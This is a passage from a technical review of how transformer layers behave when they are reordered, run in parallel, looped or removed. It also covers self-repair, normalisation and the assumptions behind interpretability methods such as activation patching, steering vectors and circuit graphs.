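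The individual differences were tiny. Just before the last of the 122 swaps, when two neighbouring blocks were still in the wrong order, the mean squared error was 0.00005, a typical error of 0.007 on a normalised output. By most standards those two blocks would count as interchangeable. The preferred orders were also almost perfectly consistent. When the solver tested swapping every pair of blocks, only 0.4% of triples were circular (A before B, B before C, C before A).

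The search had exact target predictions, so noise could not obscure a difference of 0.007. The network is also small, and its blocks interact more simply than transformer layers do, so the same search might get stuck in a language model. But the result shows that layers can nearly commute and still have a definite order. In such a network, swapping any neighbouring pair can have almost no effect, even though only one order of the whole stack reproduces the original predictions.

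## Looping, parallel running and training for reordering

Engineers have tried to make practical use of trained models' tolerance of changes to their layers. Some run two layers at once to save time, some repeat layers to get more computation out of the same weights, and some train models to work with their layers in any order. In each case, a layer or a block of consecutive layers runs somewhere new. These methods therefore test mutual readability, which is whether a layer still writes a useful update when it reads a state from another depth. They give little direct evidence on whether directions keep their meaning, because they only measure the model's answers.

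The results also bear on whether the natural module is a single layer or a block of several, and on whether tolerance for reordering comes from the architecture or from training.

### Running two layers at once

Each layer normally has to wait for the one before it. If two neighbouring layers read the same state, two processors can compute them at the same time. Calvo González and colleagues found that simply adding the two full updates was hard to run efficiently, because the two MLPs have different inputs. In the version they adopted, the layers share more:

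$$a = \text{Attn}_i(N_i(h)) + \text{Attn}_j(N_j(h))$$

$$h_{\text{next}} = h + a + \text{MLP}_i(\bar N(h+a)) + \text{MLP}_j(\bar N(h+a))$$

The processors add up their attention outputs, and both MLPs take the result as input. Each attention sublayer keeps its own normalisation weights, but the MLPs share the average of theirs, written $\bar N$, which gave better perplexity than separate weights. Layer $j$'s attention no longer receives any of layer $i$'s output, while its MLP misses only the output of layer $i$'s MLP. Layer $i$'s MLP also receives the output of layer $j$'s attention, which came after it in training.

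In the version published in 2026, Calvo González and colleagues report that, without retraining, Llama 2 7B processed 1.19 times as many tokens per second and its average benchmark accuracy fell by 1.5%. Light fine-tuning of the parallel layers recovered some of the lost accuracy.

Two MLPs can share one input and one set of normalisation weights with little loss in performance, which is good evidence that neighbouring layers can read each other's states. But this only covers adjacent layers, and in the middle of the model their states hardly differ.

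### A separate program for each question

*Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) treats the layers of a trained model as a library of functions. A program is a list of layers to run, and the ordinary forward pass is the program that runs each layer once, in order. The paper's method, PoLar, divides the model into segments of up to four layers and skips, keeps or repeats each one.

A Monte Carlo tree search tested whether good programs for skipping or repeating layers exist, by trying many and focusing on variants of those that had worked. On the easiest level of a set of mathematics problems, the search raised Qwen3-8B's score from 42.3% to 67.1% with skips only, 70.3% with repeats only and 92.4% with both. On the hardest level, the score rose from 8.6% to 44.2%. Many of the successful programs were also shorter than the ordinary pass.

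The 92.4% is the share of problems for which at least one attempted program gave the right answer. The search needs the answer key to tell which programs worked, so these scores are not accuracies in the usual sense. Li and colleagues use the search only as a diagnostic tool, and *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, which repeated the study on six models, calls the search's results an upper bound.

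The repetition included a simpler test of how much many attempts can achieve. For 72% of problems, at least one program from a fixed menu of 100 gave the right answer, compared with 28% for the ordinary pass. The menu therefore solved about 61% of the problems that the ordinary pass got wrong. If the programs succeeded independently, each would need only about a 1% chance of success on such a problem, since $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$. In a fairer comparison, with five attempts each, the five best programs solved 43% of problems and five randomly sampled answers from the unaltered model solved 37%. Changing the layers is therefore a somewhat better source of varied answers than random sampling.

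#### Choosing without the answer

A practical method must choose the program before the answer is known. Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict a program from the question alone. With one attempt per problem, Llama-3.2-3B's average score rose from 32.8% to 35.1%.

In the replication, with the original prompt, the predictor helped only models that often failed to put their answers in the required format, and it did so by correcting the format. Using the same fixed program for every question helped more. With a prompt that prevented the formatting errors, the predictor ranked the ordinary pass first in all 90 combinations of model, difficulty level and search run. So far, there is no good evidence that anyone can predict which rearrangement suits a question.

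The successful programs were also fragile. A program that corrected a wrong answer contained about two changes on average. In programs with more than one change, undoing a single one brought the error back in 45% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. Corrections were about 1.5 times as common when the wrong answer was close to the right one. The programs may mostly adjust answers the model had nearly reached, rather than produce a new line of reasoning. The tests also limited answers to 50 tokens, which left little room for written steps.

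These programs support a limited form of mutual readability. For many questions, some layer can read a state from an unusual depth without spoiling the answer, and occasionally the answer improves. The programs provide less evidence about order, because the layers still run in their trained sequence except for the jump back at the start of a repeat.

These results also don't settle how many layers make up a natural module. Li and colleagues found that 57.7% of segments in successful programs were single layers. A replication using a different search found only 21% to 38% in five of its six models. When the replication used the original search on the original data, the share was 70% to 81%, probably because that search can change several layers together only in its first move.

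### Repeating part of a trained model

Looping sends the state through the same block of layers several times. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, tried this on Gemma 2 2B without any further training. They ran a block three times and tested every possible first and last layer. Every version scored below the original model's 68.75% on WinoGrande, and some fell almost to the 50% expected from guessing.

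Lys and colleagues plausibly attribute this to layers receiving unfamiliar states. Another possible cause is that a plain loop adds the block's update several times, as the surplus copies of the centre layer did in Llama 2. Even a block that could process its own output perfectly might then overshoot.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, reduce the overshoot by taking smaller steps. Let $g(h)$ now stand for the total update of a block. Instead of adding the whole update $K$ times, they add a fraction of it:

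$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{1}{K}\,g(h_k), \qquad k = 0, \dots, K-1$$

Suppose a block multiplies the first coordinate of the state by 1.5 and leaves the second alone. One ordinary pass turns $(1, 1)$ into $(1.5, 1)$. Two ordinary passes give $(2.25, 1)$, but two half-steps, each adding half of the block's update, give $(1.25, 1)$ and then about $(1.56, 1)$. The half-steps keep the state close to what the later layers received in training, and the second is still computed from the output of the first.

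Chen and colleagues justify this by comparing a block to one coarse step in solving the differential equation $dh/dt = g(h)$. Smaller steps follow the equation's true solution more closely. But the later layers were trained on the result of the coarse step, and training never targeted the true solution. In their own illustration with a tiny network, two damped steps gave a much lower squared error (0.36) than two plain passes (2.88), but running the network without a loop gave the lowest (0.015).

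In language models, mixing the damped result with the block's ordinary output gives small improvements. The largest highlighted gain is 2.64 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The size of the block matters a good deal. With two damped steps, the average score of the 28-layer Qwen3-1.7B-Base changed as follows.

| Layers in the loop | Change in average score (points) |
|---|---|
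| 1 | +0.18 |
| 2 | +0.06 |
| 3 | +0.21 |
| 4 | +0.55 |
| 6 | −0.82 |
| 12 | −0.63 |
| All 28 | −27.73 |

Lys and colleagues found another form of damping, which averages the state after each pass with the earlier states, including the one from the ordinary forward pass. Looping layers 10 to 13 this way raised Gemma's WinoGrande score by 0.8 points to 69.53%, but each score had a standard error of 1.3 points, and they had chosen those layers using WinoGrande itself. On GSM8K, which they had not used to choose the layers, the score rose from 25.0% to 26.0%. Random noise of the same size as the loop's change to the state lowered both scores slightly, so the loop's change was probably better than an arbitrary one. Llama 3 8B gained on some benchmarks and lost on others.

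Damping also makes these loops weaker evidence about a shared space, because it keeps the state close to normal, and small changes seldom do much harm whether or not the layers can read the changed state. The failures of plain looping are easier to interpret. They show that a block's output cannot simply replace its input, but not whether the loop fails because the block cannot read the state or because it adds too much of the same update.

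#### Does a loop repay its compute?

Running $m$ of a model's $N$ layers a second time multiplies the compute per token by $(N+m)/N$. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, require a looped model to beat both the same model trained on the same data without the loop and the best use of the same compute without a loop, such as longer answers. They looped eight or nine layers in the larger models and six in the smallest, which raised the compute per token by 25% to 29%.

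| Model | Training with the loop | Without loop | With loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K only | none | 89.4% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | short fine-tuning | 44.2% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | short fine-tuning | 82.7% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | short fine-tuning | 86.5% | 85.9% |

The Qwen3.5 scores are averages over GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems. Only the 0.8-billion-parameter model gained significantly. It also passed the second test, even when a rule made both versions finish their answers in time (57.3% against 54.8%).

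The larger models still had room to improve. On harder benchmarks, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 6 to 13 points more than the 4-billion one, but looping the smaller model changed its score by less than a point. The extra passes through the same layers therefore gave these models no useful gain. Longer training might change this, because models trained with looping on tens of billions of tokens or more do benefit, while these were trained on at most about half a billion.

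### A layer or a block of layers?

Looping can also show which group of layers works as a unit, because one can arrange the same number of layer runs in two ways. With two layers $A$ and $B$, one can repeat the block, $A$-$B$-$A$-$B$, or repeat each layer in place, $A$-$A$-$B$-$B$.

Repeating a block of layers differs most from repeating each layer in place when the layers must alternate. Suppose a problem is a chain of facts, and $A$ can follow only the odd-numbered links and $B$ only the even-numbered ones. One ordinary pass follows two links. Running the block twice ($A, B, A, B$) follows four, because $A$ runs again after $B$ has followed the second link. Running each layer twice in place ($A, A, B, B$) still follows only two, because $A$'s second run comes before $B$ has followed the second link.

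Berghaus, Zela and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Adaptive Looping*, compared the two in Von, a 28-layer model with 395 million parameters that chooses among given answers in a single forward pass. They trained it with a damped loop of one to four passes over layers 9 to 17. The main test used short stories about the relative positions of objects. Training stories had at most five statements, and test stories had six to ten. The table gives the improvement on development data from one pass to four, for separately trained versions that all use the same compute.

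| How layers 9–17 repeat | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| As one block of nine | 8.7 |
| As blocks of four and five | 7.9 |
| As three blocks of three | 5.9 |
| As four pairs and a single layer | 4.0 |
| Each layer in place | 1.5 |

Repeating smaller units gave smaller gains. Layers repeated in place moved the state even further than the block did, so their smaller gain wasn't due to changing the state too little. Berghaus and colleagues conclude that it was due to the lack of feedback from later layers to earlier ones. This is strong evidence that repeating a block can do something that repeating its layers one at a time can't, at least in a model trained to loop.

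Chen and colleagues, however, found that the two kinds of loop performed about equally well in ordinary models without loop training. Their mixture-of-experts models mostly did better when each layer repeated in place. Moonlight-16B's ARC-Challenge score rose by 0.5 points that way and fell by 1.5 points with a repeated block. They attribute this to the routers, which may pick different experts on each pass through a repeated block. One clear exception was Qwen1.5-MoE, which did better on OpenBookQA with a repeated block.

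#### Models grown from copied blocks

The best evidence that blocks of layers act as modules comes from models that acquire such blocks in training. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) studied a method called MIDAS, which starts training with a shallow model and repeatedly inserts a copy of its middle block, here four layers long. Each copy diverges from the original as training continues. The final model has the same architecture as one trained at full depth from the start.

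In 24-layer models with 1.7 billion parameters, swapping single layers did little damage to either the ordinary or the grown model, except near the input. The ordinary model got worse quickly as the swapped blocks became larger, while the grown model lost relatively little accuracy with blocks of up to four layers. Swapping middle blocks of eight layers reduced the ordinary model's accuracy to chance, but the grown model still did better than chance.

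The order of layers within a block did matter. Reversing four consecutive layers hurt the grown model far more than swapping blocks of two or four, and the damage was worst when the four layers straddled a boundary between blocks. The layers of a block also seem to have regular roles. In each middle block, attention's contribution relative to the state is lowest in the first layer and highest in the last. Skipping the second layer disrupts later computation the most, and the third layer draws directly on the output of almost all earlier layers. A single layer would be a poor choice of module here because its role depends on its place in the block.

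A looped model is the extreme case of this pattern. In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) trained a model that runs a block of four layers six times in sequence. Swapping a single layer in the middle damaged this model much more than the grown or ordinary model. Exchanging two complete passes through the block changes nothing, because both use the same four layers, even though each pass depends on the result of the one before. A version with four separate layers at each end and looping only in the middle tolerated single swaps about as well as the grown model.

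Grown models also benefit from looping without any training for it. Repeating a middle block of four layers as much as doubled their accuracy on a task that involves copying words, whereas the ordinary model rarely improved. A likely reason is that, as these models grow, a copied block follows its original and has to read what an almost identical block has just written, so training favours output that the same block can use as input. This mutual readability across four layers suggests that at least the features the block uses keep their directions from its start to its end, though nobody seems to have measured those directions.

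### Architecture or training?

Skip connections make reordering possible. Networks without them failed when Veit and colleagues deleted a single layer. But models with the same architecture can differ greatly in how much reordering they tolerate and which units can be reordered, as the grown and ordinary models do.

*LayerShuffle* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2024), an older study of image classifiers, gives the starkest contrast. It took two trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and trained them further with the layers in a new random order for every batch of images. The table shows the models' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories.

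| Model | Further training | Original order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ordinary | 82.6% | below 1% |
| ViT-B/16 | shuffled | 75.2% | 62.8% |
| DeiT-B | ordinary | 81.2% | below 1% |
| DeiT-B | shuffled | 76.6% | 66.6% |

The architecture is the same in each pair of rows, so the difference comes from training. The figures below 1% look much worse than the Llama 2 results, but these shuffles moved every layer, while the Llama 2 experiments left the first and last in place.

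The models trained with shuffled layers tolerated reordering, but they scored about 5 to 7 points lower in the original order than models trained normally, and they did worse still in a random order. A fixed order evidently lets layers specialise usefully. Freiberger and colleagues also found that the shuffled layers don't each have a single function, since a layer contributes differently depending on where it runs. Giving each layer its position barely helped, probably because the incoming state already contains enough information about it. These layers can all read states from any depth, and they respond to those states in different ways.

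Looping Von, which sends layer 17's output back to layer 9, also helped only when the model was trained for it. When Berghaus and colleagues ran an ordinarily trained version with four passes, its accuracy on longer stories stayed at about 71%, and its average over all test sets fell with every added pass. With loop training, four passes gave 86% on the longer stories.

#### Tolerance during pretraining

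Tolerance should stay roughly constant during training if it is a fixed property of the architecture. Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering Amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, tracked it in five models from about 10% of the way through training to the end. At each stage they deleted one layer at a time, excluding the first and last, and counted how often the model's top prediction changed.

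The trend differed between models. In six training runs of Pythia-160M, deleting a layer changed 29% of top predictions early in training and 37% at the end. In OLMo-2 7B, the share on general text fell from 14.6% to 13.1% during training. The five models were each tested on up to three kinds of text. The share rose in eight combinations of model and text and fell in three, all of them with OLMo-2 7B.

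The ranking of layers by importance changed more slowly. The rank correlation between the layers' effects had a median of 0.91 for neighbouring stages and was 0.68 between the first and last stages. In a typical case, a fifth of the layers accounted for about two thirds of the total change. The ranking could reflect the architecture, for instance because early layers always have more layers after them, or the model could have learned it in the first tenth of training. The measurements start at 10% of training, so they cannot distinguish these explanations.

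Deleting a layer can become more damaging because the layer writes more or because the rest of the model becomes more sensitive to the loss. Tao and colleagues separated these causes in Pythia and found that deletion became more damaging because the layers were writing more. The missing update grew from 0.39 to 0.59 times the size of the state, while the change in the output for missing updates of matched size fell by about 9%.

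These experiments delete layers, so they don't directly show how tolerance for reordering develops. But larger updates should make reordering more damaging too, and Kim and Lim's finding that interactions grow during pretraining also suggests this. Tao and colleagues' method of matching the size of the disturbance could also be used with swaps, to test whether a model tolerates reordering because its layers depend little on one another or only because they make small updates.

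## When a layer can be analysed on its own

Modular analysis means describing the parts of a model one at a time and then combining the descriptions. With layers as the parts, it rests on four premises:

1. *Summation.* The model's output is a sum of contributions from its layers.
2. *Same meaning.* A direction in the residual stream stands for the same property wherever a layer reads it.
3. *Independence.* A layer's contribution depends little on what the other layers write.
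4. *Tolerance.* After a researcher alters one layer, later layers still receive states they can handle.

If all four conditions hold, a researcher can describe each layer separately, add the descriptions together and check them by experiment. Tolerance matters only for the checking, because a description of the intact model could be correct even if every attempt to test it broke the model.

Two of the premises for analysing a layer on its own appear to hold only partly. Directions keep roughly the same meaning across a few middle layers, but not across a whole model. Layers become less independent during training, and in trained models the interaction between neighbouring layers is often more than half the size of the later layer's update.

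### Does the output add up?

The final state is exactly the sum of the embedding and all the updates. Call these contributions $c_i$. The score of token $k$ before the softmax is then

$$s_k = \frac{1}{r}\sum_i w_k\cdot c_i$$

where $w_k$ is the token's output direction, including the learned normalisation weights, and $r$ is the root mean square of the final state. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) splits the difference between two answers' scores in this way. The parts added up to the model's own figure with an average error of 0.045 nats in a Qwen model and 0.048 in SmolLM3.

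The sum works for any one text, but $r$ depends on every contribution. For example, a stream might have two coordinates, with a token's score being the first coordinate after normalisation. One layer adds $(6, 0)$, and the rest of the model adds either $(1, 1)$ or $(1, 7)$.

| | Rest is (1, 1) | Rest is (1, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | (7, 1) | (7, 7) |
| Divisor $r$ | 5 | 7 |
| Token's score | 1.4 | 1.0 |
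| Layer's share of the score, $6/r$ | 1.2 | 0.86 |
| Score without the layer | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Drop when the layer is missing | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The layer writes the same vector in both cases, and the rest of the model differs only in the second coordinate, which doesn't directly affect the token's score. Yet removing the layer lowers the score twice as much in one case as in the other. With $(1, 1)$, the layer's share of the score is three times the drop, because removing the layer also shrinks the divisor, which raises the contribution of what remains.

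Researchers usually hold $r$ at its original value, as *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) does. This makes the shares add up, but it also causes the 49% average error that Baroni and colleagues measured in GPT-2 Small. The error was zero in their version of the model without normalisation.

Holding the divisor fixed can also hide what a component does. The last MLP of GPT-2 Medium contains "confidence neurons", which write long vectors that affect all token scores about equally. They work mainly by changing $r$. Baroni and colleagues took three of these neurons and, one at a time, replaced each neuron's activity with its average value. The loss changed in the original model but not in the one without normalisation.

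For a single prediction, normalisation divides all components by the same number, so holding that number constant doesn't change their ranking by share. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) makes this point and, for heads in early layers, ranks normalisation as the mildest of three sources of error. The other two are failures of independence, because later attention and later MLPs can amplify, cancel or transform what a head wrote.

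### Self-repair

A component's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to a token's score while everything else stays fixed. Its total effect is how far the score falls when the component is removed and the rest of the model runs without it. One would expect the total effect to be larger, since removing a component should also damage later ones that use its output.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the opposite for most layers and prompts. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model 1,209 factual statements to complete, and replaced the output of single layers with output from other prompts. After they removed an attention sublayer in the middle of the model, later components restored about 70% of the score the answer had lost. One later attention sublayer contributed more, and late MLPs that had been lowering the answer's score lowered it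 less.

Self-repair, in which the rest of the model compensates for a deleted layer, can make that layer look unimportant. If an attention sublayer adds 1.0 to the right answer's score and the rest of the model restores 70% of that after the sublayer is deleted, the score drops by only 0.3. A small deletion effect therefore doesn't prove that a layer does little in the intact model.

Self-repair also occurs on ordinary text and for single attention heads. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it in several model families. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied greatly between tokens, and removing a head sometimes raised the score. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, removed the neurons and attention channels that contributed most to a prediction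 in a 12-layer model. The score fell by only 42% to 50% of their summed contributions.

#### The part due to normalisation

Some self-repair involves no reaction by later layers. If the divisor changes from $r$ to $r'$, Rushing and Nanda show that the score of a token changes by

$$\Delta s = \left(\frac{r}{r'} - 1\right)s + \frac{r}{r'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the removed head's direct effect, calculated with the old divisor. In the $(1, 1)$ case above, this gives $4 \times 1.4 - 5 \times 1.2 = -0.4$. Real divisors change much less, but scores can be large. With a score of 15 and a ratio of 1.02, the first term alone is 0.3, enough to account for all the self-repair of a head with a direct effect of 0.5.

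Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation compensated for about 30% of each head's direct effect on the tokens where that head mattered most, averaged across many layers. They treat this figure as rough because they had to cut off extreme values. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) attributes at most 4.5% of the responses it examines to normalisation. The two figures may be compatible, because Rushing and Nanda measured the score of one token, while Ahmad and colleagues measured the difference between the scores for "true" and "false". Rescaling changes a quantity in proportion to its size, and the difference between two scores is often much smaller than either score.

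#### Backup or counterweight?

If self-repair comes from components that become active only after damage, deletion produces behaviour that the intact model never shows, and tolerance fails. If those components were already responding to the removed part, independence fails, and a good description of the intact model should include their response.

The best-known candidates for backups are in GPT-2 Small. Given a text about Mary and John in which John gives a drink to someone, three "name-mover" heads help the model predict "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three reduces Mary's lead over John, initially 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the combined damage from removing each one alone.

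Gong and colleagues also prove that testing heads one at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant head. Their method measures the effect of deleting each head with the three name-movers present and again with them removed, then ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. It ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. However, it requires already knowing which heads to remove first.

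Ahmad and colleagues argue that most compensation was there all along. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed this signal in steps, from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$) through a neutral one (0) to its value for the opposite statement (−1), and measured the contribution $E$ of later components. It roughly followed a straight line:

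$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A negative $\gamma$ means the component counteracts the signal in the intact model and does so less as the signal weakens. Suppose an early neuron adds 1.0 to a score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the early neuron also removes the response, so the score falls by only 0.3. A backup that switches on should instead do nothing until the signal has fallen far enough.

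Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In GPT-2 Small's name task, seven of the ten testable heads fit the line, all with negative slopes. This is good evidence that much self-repair is a failure of independence, but it doesn't rule out dormant backups, since three heads didn't fit. In the four larger models, the researchers chose components that write words related to truth or falsity, so the proportion of negative slopes may not hold elsewhere.

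### States the model never produces

An intervention can also mislead when it gives the expected result. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common interventions push states outside the range a model normally produces. In its constructed examples, such a state can produce the output the researcher's hypothesis predicts by activating a hidden pathway that the model doesn't otherwise use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that this is hard to detect in a real network because nobody knows which interventions worked for the right reason, and because an unusual state may be harmless if it differs only in directions that later layers ignore.

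The reordering experiments give some evidence that layers tolerate unfamiliar inputs, because the middle layers of Llama 2 still wrote useful updates after a shuffle. But this tolerance can make a hypothesis harder to test. When a model receives a strange state, it may give a plausible answer for the wrong reason instead of failing visibly.

### What each method assumes

Few methods need all four premises.

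| Method | Summation | Same meaning | Independence | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributing output scores | Yes | No | Only to predict the effect of a removal | No |
| Activation patching | No | Only between different layers | Only to add up separate results | Yes |
| Steering vectors | No | Only if used at another layer | Only to predict combined effects | Yes |
| Circuit graphs | Yes, for each part's input | Only if read from the weights | Outside the circuit's connections | For testing |
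| Searching for modules | No | No | Between groups | For testing |

#### Attributing output scores

Direct logit attribution divides a token's score among the components that wrote to the residual stream. It doesn't require a direction to mean the same thing in every layer, because it compares every contribution with the same output direction. But it measures only direct effects on the score, so it can miss earlier components that later ones depend on. In an induction circuit, the head that records which token came before each position may get no credit, because it affects the score only through a later head.

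Even an exact sum of contributions doesn't settle which parts of a model matter, because the results also depend on how one counts. Oskin counted the neurons and attention channels needed to account for 90% of a prediction. The median was 53 when positive and negative contributions could cancel, and 23,971 when Oskin ignored their signs, because the opposing contributions were about twenty times as large as the net result.

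#### Activation patching

Patching copies a component's activity from a run on one text into a run on another and measures how the output changes. The copied activity normally goes back to the same place in the model, so patching works even if a direction has a different meaning at every layer. It also works when components depend on each other, because it measures the total effect, including any self-repair. But adding up the effects of separate patches requires the components to be independent, as the eleven name-predicting heads show.

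Patching every component takes many runs, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. Baroni and colleagues tested these estimates on 480 prompts of the Mary-and-John kind and found them no better in the model without normalisation, which many had suspected was a major source of error. The other nonlinear parts of the model probably cause the errors.

#### Adding a steering vector

If a researcher derives a steering vector from one layer and adds it at the same layer, it can affect later layers much as the feature it imitates would. Adding it at a distant layer works only if the direction has the same meaning there, which isn't a safe assumption for most features.

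Depth also affects how much of an added vector reaches the output. In Oskin's model, a vector written before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction at the end, while one written in the last third kept up to eight tenths. These vectors came from edited neurons, so they are only a rough guide to steering. Ahmad and colleagues found straight-line responses that levelled off once they pushed the signal beyond its value for the opposite statement, so doubling a steering vector may not double its effect.

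#### Circuit graphs

A circuit graph allows parts to depend on each other, but only along a limited set of connections, so it requires a weaker form of independence than a layer-by-layer description does. Li and Subramani found that disabling one task's circuit of heads and MLPs hurt other tasks almost as much as that task, which suggests that even this weaker independence is hard to achieve with large components.

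With one extraction method, a median of 89% of the components in an example's circuit appeared in the circuits of at least half of the task's examples. For circuits of single neurons, the median was 4%. Disabling a task's own neuron circuit still lowered its accuracy by 29 percentage points more than disabling another task's neuron circuit did. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, tested in one model, behaved much like neuron circuits.

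The choice of method affected which components were selected more than the choice of task did. Two extraction methods applied to the same task agreed on only 23% of the heads and MLPs that either selected, while one of those methods applied to two different tasks selected circuits with a 56% overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs, so a description of a layer based on one task is likely to miss much of what its MLP does. Addition was an exception. Disabling the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on other tasks.

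Finding a small circuit that produces a prediction doesn't show that the model relies on that circuit alone, because other circuits may produce the same prediction. Oskin searched for small sets of neurons and attention channels that could produce the model's chosen token with all the others at that position set to zero. The median set had eight members out of 46,080. When a second search began from a random set, its result typically overlapped with the first by about 31%, and in a fifth of cases the two results had no members in common.

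#### Searching for groups that serve one task

Researchers can also look for modules without assuming that they match layers. A 2022 forum post, *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, tried this on two of Meta's OPT models, with 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters. It proposed that if a module for writing code exists, removing everything else should leave a model that continues even Shakespeare with code. Nobody ran this demanding test. The post rejected clustering the weights as a graph, because attention is hard to represent that way, and tried two other approaches.

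The first approach was to look for a bottleneck where one module might pass a short summary to another. Skip connections carry the whole state past any bottleneck, so the analysis covered single sublayers without them. Attention showed no clear bottleneck. The MLP did, but this can be explained by OPT's MLPs setting negative values to zero, since the neurons this silences cannot pass on any change in the input.

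The other approach compared activity on four news articles, three machine-learning papers and three pieces of code. At some layers, activity was similar among the papers and among the pieces of code, but there was little similarity among the news articles. This is weak evidence of modules, because similar texts would also produce similar activity in a model without them. The post found no strong evidence either way. Li and Subramani's neuron circuits are better evidence of specialised units, though too few neurons recur across examples to form a fixed group for each task.

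### Building separation into the model

Designers can also train models whose parts are easier to separate. In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) split the residual stream into two vectors. Attention writes only to a token stream, which starts as the embedding, and MLPs write only to a context stream, which starts at zero. The design can also restrict how attention heads exchange information. In the version they recommend, a single number sets how much of one head's content passes to another, so a researcher can read the connections from a small table.

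| Connections between heads | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 2.42 | |
| One number per pair of heads in attention | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| None in attention | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| None in attention or MLPs | 2.62 | 7.9% |

The loss increases of 2.5% and 7.9% correspond to perplexity increases of about 6% and 22%. They leave out the effect of splitting the stream, because all four versions already have two streams. In a separate comparison, splitting the stream raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67. If that increase simply adds to the recommended design's 2.5%, the design has a perplexity about 16% higher than an ordinary transformer's, though the two experiments used different vocabularies and training lengths.

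The restrictions encouraged specialisation. In a version with no connections between attention heads, one head picked out the word a pronoun refers to in 48% of cases, compared with 25% to 30% for heads in the unrestricted model. But the models had fewer than 30 million parameters and were trained on school materials, so it is unknown how much the restrictions would worsen a large model trained on varied text.

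Separate streams show which type of sublayer wrote something, which helps with summation. They do less for independence, because the MLPs and the attention weights still read both streams combined. One reason Kerce and Fox give for their design is that ordinary models can compensate for interventions. Testing whether the design reduces this self-repair would require removing heads from both ordinary and separate-stream models and comparing the drop in score with each head's direct effect.
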